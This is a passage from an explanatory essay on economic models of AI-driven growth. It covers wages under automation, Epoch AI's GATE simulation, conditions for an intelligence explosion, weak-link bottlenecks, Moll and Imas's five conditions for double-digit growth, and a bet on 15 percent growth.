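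Wages can also rise if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain by specialising, and the total wages of the existing workers rise, although workers in some occupations lose. The table gives Trammell and Korinek's long-run results for automated production, assuming that inventors turn to improving machines instead of helping workers.

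| How well machines replace people | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well but imperfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Perfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Well but imperfectly, with limited natural resources | Faster than before | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfectly, with limited natural resources | Faster than before | Falls to zero | Fall towards zero |

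Wages can be high even if labour's share of income is near zero, because a tiny share of a very large economy can still be a lot of money.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and carried on as before, they would produce as much as they used to, so in a competitive economy total wages outside the zone can't be lower than that. Wages outside the zone also have a ceiling, because no employer would pay more for a worker than for the computing power that could replace them. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls to zero, but total wages stay above their old level.

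Wages can still fall in Korinek and Suh's model because workers there also need capital. With their numbers, the yearly rent on a unit of capital roughly triples, from 0.16 to 0.50 units of output. Workers in a zone without AI would have to pay the higher rent, which would reduce their wages by the same two-thirds. Wages therefore fall when demand from AI raises the price of something workers need, such as machines, land or energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when other scarce inputs matter, but thinks the losses would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

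Scarce resources can lower wages even without AGI. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that earn 10 percent of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Automated research, by contrast, makes machines and workers more productive, so wages can start rising again even after labour is no longer scarce.

New kinds of jobs would not necessarily protect wages. Trammell and Korinek accept that technology has always created new tasks, but argue that once machines match all the human abilities that tasks require, they can do the new tasks too. Customers may still want a human priest, nurse or athlete. Total spending on horses and sailboats hasn't approached zero since engines replaced them, and spending on human services might not either. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even when machines can do everything,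 if enough jobs are reserved for people.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If algorithms are the limit and computing power is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as an algorithm can do it. Workers then take an immediate pay cut when their last remaining task becomes automatable.

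### GATE: making automation depend on investment

Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given, whereas in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) it depends on how much the economy invests. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a simulation that anyone can run online. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

Investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Developers can use it to train larger AI models, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, or to run more copies of a model, which adds to the supply of digital workers. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more chips and research. The economic model includes several factors that slow growth, such as the cost of expanding capital quickly, limits on energy and the heat that computers give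 off.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin said the default settings give world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027. Both put the chance of growth that fast at about one in a thousand, Benzell mainly because average output would have to jump across the whole world economy, including among people who mine ore by hand. Fradkin doubted that housing or medical research could speed up so quickly. The default path looks clearly too fast for 2027, since that year is about to begin and AI's effect on total productivity still appears small.

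Several assumptions drive the result:

- **The automation curve.** The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Benzell and Fradkin see no real justification for that shape, and they think Epoch AI modelled chips in too much detail and automation in too little.
- **The starting point.** The simulation begins with 10 percent of tasks already automated. Benzell had no idea where the number came from.
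- **Substitution between tasks.** A single elasticity covers every pair of tasks. Benzell asked how anyone could estimate it for trimming hedges and driving buses.
- **Foresight.** An imaginary planner makes all investment decisions for the good of society and, in the baseline, knows in advance how much compute automation will need. Real investors don't know this, so they would probably build more slowly.

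Fradkin also questioned whether automating a task always saves work. Software transcribes their podcast, but without it they would probably have no transcript, so the automation frees little of anyone's time.

Epoch AI acknowledges many of the model's limits, including that it leaves out the supply and quality of training data, new kinds of tasks, and productivity growth unrelated to AI. Users can change the main inputs, and an optional setting lets investors start out uncertain and learn as AI develops, which should make investment more cautious. Fradkin conceded that macroeconomists also use a single elasticity as a shortcut all the time. He and Benzell credited GATE with connecting the right three parts (computing, automation and the wider economy), and Benzell liked its distinction between training models and running them.

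GATE is therefore more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

### Could such growth last?

At 18 percent a year, an economy doubles about every four years and is 27 times as large after 20. The steady growth of the past century makes that hard to believe. Trammell and Korinek reply that steady growth is itself historically unusual, since world growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. That precedent shows that growth can accelerate, but not that it could do so within a few years.

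In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They belong to the post-growth school, which opposes making GDP growth a goal in wealthy countries. They expect that if AI makes factories more efficient, people will respond by producing and consuming more, and the larger size of the economy will outweigh the efficiency gains.

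Trammell and Korinek think energy is unlikely to be a hard limit in the foreseeable future, because people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. This argument doesn't address pollution or damage to nature. Also, if energy use grew in step with output at 18 percent a year, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in a little over 50 years. Growth that fast could continue for longer only if each unit of output took much less energy to produce.

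## Could automating AI research speed up the whole economy within years?

Most short-timeline scenarios depend on AI that can do AI research. AI that could do nearly all work might take decades to arrive through ordinary progress, but only a few years if each improvement in AI added to the research effort behind the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1966. He thought that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

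Whether it would follow depends mainly on how quickly good ideas run out.

### Diminishing returns to research

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. One early gain in AI came from removing duplicated text from training data, and Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this discovery can't be made again. Economists use a number, β, to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. If technology improves by 1 percent, research effort has to rise by β percent to keep progress at the same rate. For the American economy, Korinek and colleagues use an estimate of 3.1. Research effort has grown by about 3.1 percent a year since the Second World War, while total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by about 1 percent a year.

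In a simple model, technology improves at the rate

growth of A = δ × R / A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. If R stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. But suppose that A is the quality of AI software, that AI does all the research, and that AI twice as good does twice as much of it. Then R rises in proportion to A, and

growth of A = constant × A^(1−β)

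Growth speeds up as the software improves if β is below 1, but slows down if β is above 1, even though AI is improving itself. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes a year.

| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Economists call the end of that period a singularity, though physical limits would prevent growth from reaching it.

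Many writers use r instead of β. Here r equals 1/β, and it is the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

### Linking software to chips and the rest of the economy

Better software could also help people design chips, run factories and develop drugs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models several kinds of research that feed into each other. Software research produces better algorithms, hardware research produces better chips, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. The amount of work AI can do depends on the number and quality of chips and the quality of the software.

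Two feedback loops connect these sectors. In the technological loop, more AI labour produces better software and chips, which supply more AI labour. In the economic loop, more AI labour raises output, and the extra income pays for more chips and research.

Growth becomes explosive if

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(s × β_A) + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, f_A in general research and f_Y in ordinary production. Each β measures diminishing returns in the corresponding kind of research, and s is the labour share of income.

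Suppose AI labour increases by 1 percent. Effort in software research then rises by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S percent better. Hardware improves in the same way. General research raises productivity by f_A/β_A percent, and dividing by s accounts for the extra machines and buildings that a more productive economy accumulates. AI's direct contribution to production adds f_Y percent to output. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, the number of chips rises by the same percentage as output. The four terms therefore add up to the extra AI labour that the first 1 percent eventually creates. If the total is more than 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the one before.

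Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, with a labour share of 0.6. The table shows the condition calculated for three cases, with rounded entries.

| Term | 13.3 percent automated everywhere | 20 percent of hardware research only | All software research, 5 percent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.13 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
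| General research | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Production | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Hardware matters so much because diminishing returns to hardware research have been very weak. After chips double in quality, 15 percent more research effort keeps them improving at the same rate. In general research, maintaining the rate of improvement after productivity doubles takes more than eight times the effort.

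The effect of automation on growth rises steeply near the threshold for explosive growth. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues say that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent would make growth explosive. Just above the threshold, the explosion could still take many decades. In a case well above it, a simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

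The simulation's six-year period wouldn't necessarily begin with OpenAI's planned automated researcher, since the simulation assumes that AI does all software research and OpenAI expects its system to work under human supervision. Reaching 5 percent automation elsewhere isn't trivial either, since Korinek and colleagues' figure for mid-2026 is 1.4 percent, including work in which AI only assists people. AI research is surely more automated than the average, but outsiders can't check by how much. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each one, but has published only the totals.

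### How reliable is the software estimate?

With β at 1, full automation of software research contributes exactly 1.00, which is the threshold for explosive growth. A slightly different estimate would change the conclusion about whether software progress could become explosive on its own.

Tadepalli's paper and Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, both collect estimates of r from different kinds of software.

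| Software | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.2–1.4 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |

Language models are the closest match to today's AI, but the estimate for them ranges from 1.1 to 3.2. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for AI software after allowing for limited experiments. At 0.5, the third case above would total only 0.83 and growth would not explode. At 2, it would total 2.33.

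Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that software research alone could sustain an acceleration. Its estimate is 65 percent for chip technology alone and 80 percent for chip production alone, where robots would build factories to make more chips. The estimate rises to 90 percent if all three feedback loops operate. Forethought based these figures on judgment rather than a model, and did not account for regulation or other human obstacles.

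Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance institute GovAI, ran a more careful test of a software-only explosion, with no additional chips or people. The test separates capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks people still have to do, and capability gains alone spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

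For efficiency, the returns are

r = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, based mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

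Capability returns look more favourable. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses this trend to estimate capability returns of 3.45, again with a wide range, from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Slow efficiency growth is the more likely obstacle. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

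The data are also weak. The efficiency figures cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and the staff figures go back only to late 2022. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't establish the returns to research either, because those depend on how much progress each unit of research effort produces, and AI has also been adding to the effort.

### Computing power for experiments

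Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers, human or AI, need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so adding many more AI researchers could speed up progress using existing chips. In a second model, which accounted for the need to run larger experiments as the leading AI models grow, the elasticity of substitution was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Limited data on research computing and wages make it hard to choose between the two models.

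Progress would continue even under the second result, because companies keep buying chips. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort could grow only that fast, and β in software is 1, software would settle into improving about 3.3-fold a year. This is close to its pace since 2012, with the computing power needed to train a model of given quality falling by about two-thirds a year. So a severe shortage of experiments would leave software progress at roughly its historical rate for as long as the chip boom lasted.

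### When research tasks hold one another back

The 13 percent threshold assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so that enough AI labour can always make up for scarce human work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same assumption in a model where thinking counts for 70 percent of research and physical work and equipment for 30 percent. If AI multiplied the thinking by 1,000 while physical work and equipment stayed the same, research effort would rise 126-fold (1,000^0.7). With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise only 3.3-fold.

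Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that research is usually closer to the second case. A study he co-wrote estimated how members of research teams complement each other in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. For the median field, the result corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. The study compared people rather than machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points to tools such as AlphaFold, which made predicting the shapes of proteins, an important step in drug design, radically more productive without speeding up the whole process much.

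Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rate of progress is then multiplied by

1 / (⅔ × ρ)²

where ρ is the fraction of people's present research tasks that they still do.

| Human research tasks taken over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

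The first row rests on an optimistic assumption, that every microscope and particle accelerator becomes infinitely productive along with the computers. If AI did only half of the machines' work, the speed-up would be 1.44 times. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration, and even a data centre full of geniuses would not meet that standard unless it could take over more than half of human researchers' work.

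Whole fields can be weak links too, so slow progress in medicine, construction or energy would limit how much fast progress in software helps the economy. Even so, Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be about 50 times as rich in 150 years as they are today.

Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. In Jones's own formula, each halving of the work left to people quadruples the maximum speed-up, so the limit would keep rising if the human share kept halving quickly. Tadepalli's capability condition applies a version of this argument to AI research, with an elasticity of 0.61, and it held in 85 percent of the simulations.

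This answer is fairly convincing for software but less so for chips. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, slides for an April 2026 conference, Oettl notes that AI can write and test software thousands of times without touching the physical world, whereas new chips and drugs need physical tests. Yet hardware supplies two-thirds of the total when 13 percent of tasks are automated everywhere. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up about 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, which would cut hardware's full contribution from 5 to 3. The threshold would then be 18 percent of tasks everywhere, or 33 percent in hardware research alone. Experts cited by Forethought also think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, so past returns may overstate future ones.

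The six-year singularity is therefore best read as what happens without the bottlenecks. Even with them, a large acceleration in AI software within a few years looks plausible. The whole economy could speed up as quickly only if chip research and much ordinary work also stopped depending on slow physical and human steps.

### Why the Anthropic Institute's model finds almost no gain

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the paper on explosive growth and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030, but research plays almost no role in the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, faster research makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI.

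The number is small because of how Korinek and colleagues model research. Society spends a given share of GDP on it, so AI helps research only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research spending both end up 32 percent above their no-AI paths. Because ideas get harder to find, that increase in spending would eventually enlarge the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent. But ideas accumulate slowly. The larger budget raises their growth rate from 1.67 percent a year to at most about 2.2 percent, and most of the extra budget arrives only shortly before 2030.

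The other model lacks several of the loops in Davidson and colleagues' model. It has no separate research sectors for software and chips, and new ideas don't help AI take over more tasks or do them better. Both models use the same estimate of 3.1 for general research, so they differ little on that part. Removing the software and hardware terms from the explosion condition raises the threshold from 13 to 65 percent of all tasks.

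Korinek and colleagues instead choose the path of AI progress as an input. They say any gains from AI improving itself are in effect "hard-coded" into the assumed productivity gains. An automated AI researcher could be the reason AI advances so fast in the extreme scenario without adding anything to the 0.6 percent, which measures only how much a richer economy would gain from its larger research budget. They call their results for innovation "likely a lower bound".

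In the extreme scenario, AI has automated about 27 percent of the economy's work by 2030 (it affects 30 percent of the work and automates nine-tenths of that). If research were automated to the same degree, the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition would be 2.0, twice the level at which growth explodes. But the scenario's economy has weak links, so passing the 13 percent threshold would not be enough. AI would also have to keep automating the remaining tasks quickly, including physical work, which only people do in the Institute's model.

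## Why might growth stay moderate even if the milestones are met?

Output also depends on the tasks that AI does badly, so AI companies could meet every milestone without growth rising much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, and it hasn't made its owner 100 million times as productive. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read the scans. In slides from May 2026, Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, because they do much more than read scans.

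### How much would free software add?

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, while the output of everything else stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would add 2 percent (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). Cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP on their rough count, and doing all of it infinitely well would add 50 percent.

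Their preferred elasticity is lower, at 0.3, and gives smaller gains. The table shows the formula's results for several elasticities.

| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 0.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| One-third | 11 percent | 19 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |
| One-half | 19 percent | 35 percent | 100 percent | 700 percent |

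The published version of Jones's essay, in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, has a similar example. According to Conversable Economist, Jones counts cognitive labour as half of the economy's inputs there, and replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent, which matches an elasticity of substitution of 0.2.

The formula leaves out what displaced workers do next. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the exponent would rise to 1/(1−σ). Making a third of the economy infinitely productive would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 125 percent instead of 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. The smaller numbers therefore apply best to a period too short for many people to change occupation.

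There is decent evidence that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, because the estimates also reflect firms automating new tasks. They also find that the share of national income going to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept multiplying. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share on it.

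*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that numbers estimated before modern AI may not hold once AI changes the economy. This objection to the elasticity is weaker than it seems. A hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing, whoever does them, so a robot nurse would remove a weak link without making diagnosis a better substitute for nursing. But firms can also redesign their work to need less of a scarce task. For example, a builder short of electricians could buy factory-wired wall panels. If AI made such redesigns easy, the old estimates would be too low.

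### What automation has done since 1950

When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti write this as

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' yearly improvement − people's)

Productivity in American private business has grown by roughly 1.2 percent a year since 1950 (1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6). Nearly all of that growth came from machines improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

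They then estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become very good at about a third of tasks, but the people doing the rest would have limited output. On this view, growth depends on automating more kinds of work, and improving machines at work they already do adds little.

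Output, hours and capital come from official statistics, but no agency records which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today, then estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

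For now, the direction of the result is more believable than the 87 percent figure, which depends heavily on these judgments and on the elasticity. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth is 57 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen without new automation. In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti had put automation's share of past growth at around half. They label the March version of the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the classification many times.

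### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use this history to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This feedback speeds up growth in both of their simulations, but weak links slow it down.

In the first simulation, automation continues as it has across private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with steady growth. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, but even that takes about 40 years from the start of the simulation.

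The real economy is not on the second path, which starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

The first simulation is less pessimistic about the long run than it looks. Its growth rate eventually approaches

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly each round of ideas and automation feeds the next. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, that is 19 percent a year. The economy just takes an extremely long time to get there. If 3 percent of tasks could never be automated, growth would instead fall to about 0.5 percent in the end, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Yet the paths with and without that restriction are indistinguishable for 75 years. Whether machines will ever do the last few tasks therefore hardly matters to anyone planning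 for the 2030s.

In the newer results in Jones's May slides, the first simulation barely changes, but the second, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", shows faster growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who discussed the paper in July, reports that growth in the second simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040 and that the elasticity is now 0.2. A lower elasticity should by itself slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

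### Could AI remove the weak links faster?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because AI can now learn almost any kind of task. Earlier machines each did one job, so firms automated the economy piece by piece. A system that learns across tasks could take on many at once. The industry data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, so they would hardly show this shift.

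The disagreement is greatest over physical work. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will probably still do some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. On this view, robot software already learns about as well as people do and mostly needs more data and computing power, while the hardware needs only ordinary engineering.

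Part of the evidence for this is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. The argument is strong for work on a computer, given the rapid progress of AI agents in 2026, but much weaker for robots, because METR's trend doesn't measure physical skill. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them.

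Even if good robots arrived on schedule, it would take time to build them. If factories made one million in 2030 and doubled production every year, they would not have built 170 million, roughly the number of American workers, until 2037.

Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is true of any weak link that building more machines can remove, but not of energy or land. Bayesian Investor expects limits much like energy to slow growth after 2030.

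*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, which responds to an earlier version of the model, suggests several changes to it. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines at all tasks through one common process. In practice, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on it. The essay also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI instead of with the population. Both changes would speed up growth, and both seem realistic. But the essay doesn't build the revised model, so it can't show by how much. Inventors have also had a reason to work on expensive bottlenecks throughout the period the historical data cover.

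Growth is much faster in a rival model, GATE, which is Epoch AI's simulation of AI investment and automation. Epoch AI found that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. That figure isn't comparable to the 81 percent of tasks that Jones and Tonetti count as already automated in an economy growing by 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti count everything that machines have taken over in a list of tasks from 1950, such as threshing grain, while GATE starts with 10 percent automated. GATE also automates tasks far faster, and much of its growth comes from that speed.

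Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules out a tenfold acceleration. That is a fair conclusion about what is possible, but it leaves open how likely such an acceleration is within a few years.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) list five assumptions that must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth, and they doubt that all of them will. They agree with AI companies about the technology, describing themselves as "extremely bullish on AI", and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They also accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from innocuous-looking inputs.

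1. Firms must automate quickly throughout the economy. An AI that could draft sound court judgments tomorrow would shorten no queues until courts agreed to use it.
2. People must keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap. They may instead turn to what Imas calls relational goods, which he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as products that people value partly because a human took part. If films became free and audiences spent the savings on live theatre, the supply of actors would limit growth.
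3. Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, recalls the writer Martin Ford's warning that people who depend on jobs for their income are also the customers.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value. Jones worries, for example, that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. Breaking one link can stop a whole chain, so he thinks weak links may bring the harms of AI forward even as they delay its benefits.
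5. AI must automate research and make technology itself improve explosively. Drug trials would work against this if they still took years after AI had designed the drugs.

New firms could weaken the first obstacle. A start-up can organise itself around AI from the start, without persuading anyone to give up an old routine, and then take customers from slower rivals. This could happen quickly in advertising or software, but it would take longer in hospitals, electricity or housing, where a newcomer needs licences, land and expensive equipment. Growth from a small base also takes time. If AI-based firms had 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would still have only 32 percent after five years.

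The five assumptions are also connected. AI good enough to automate research would probably help firms automate everything else, and governments could tax those who gain from AI and give displaced workers money to spend. A short burst of double-digit growth may not need the fifth assumption. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent while AI's help with research adds almost nothing, although that scenario assumes rapid AI progress. Rapid growth is harder to achieve without the second assumption. If spending shifts to whatever machines can't supply, weak links will limit growth again, however well AI does everything else.

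Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Even this moderate outcome would be more than double the usual American growth rate and above the 3.5 percent that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected after rapid AI progress.

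Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. The economy would double in that time with growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while 16.6 percent would make it ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Growth also won't rise immediately, and if it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for the economy to double within the 15 years.

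They suspect that AI insiders expect so much partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where change has been dramatic. Economists can make a similar mistake by extrapolating from 150 years of steady growth.

### Ceilings and delays over five years

Some of these obstacles limit how much richer AI can make the economy. These include tasks that machines can never do and goods that people want only from other people. Other obstacles, such as slow adoption, retraining and the time it takes to build robots, only delay the gain. But the same gain produces much lower annual growth when it is spread over more years.

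The table shows how many percentage points the earlier example would add to annual growth if the gain were spread evenly over 5, 15 or 30 years. In that example, machines become infinitely productive at a third of the economy.

| Total gain in output | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 percent (σ = 0.3, workers don't move) | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50 percent (σ = 0.5, workers don't move) | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
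| 78 percent (σ = 0.3, workers move) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 125 percent (σ = 0.5, workers move) | 17.6 | 5.6 | 2.7 |

If the gain takes 30 years, growth stays in single digits for every elasticity in the table, so delay alone is enough to keep it moderate. If the gain arrives in five years, growth, including the 2 percent expected without AI, ranges from about 5.5 percent to almost 20 percent, depending on the ceiling.

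Over five years, delays are therefore the main reason to expect moderate growth. No plausible rollout would make every office task infinitely productive by 2031, and ceilings matter only if adoption is very fast. Even then, the lower rows require millions of office workers to find other work within the same five years, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

Some delays also act as fixed limits over a period this short. A country can build more power stations in 20 years, but over five it must rely largely on those that already exist or are under construction. The elasticity then determines how much the shortage slows growth.

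### The bet on 15 percent growth

Moll has bet $40,000 on his view against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth (2026)* sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August.

MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems too. The stakes rise with inflation, and nobody has put money in escrow.

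The odds of four to one imply a 20 percent chance of such growth. Anyone who puts the chance above 20 percent should like MacAskill's side of the bet, and anyone who puts it below should like Moll's, so we can't infer either side's actual estimate from the odds. The people betting on fast growth may also be more confident than the odds suggest, because they would collect their winnings in a much richer world, where an extra $100,000 might matter less to them.

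A 15 percent threshold is demanding. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is 15.4 percent in 2030. If the population grew by half a percent, that would be about 14.8 percent per person, just below the threshold. If growth peaked at 12 percent, Moll would win the bet, even though he and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely.

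## How is a scenario to 2030 built, and what does it show?

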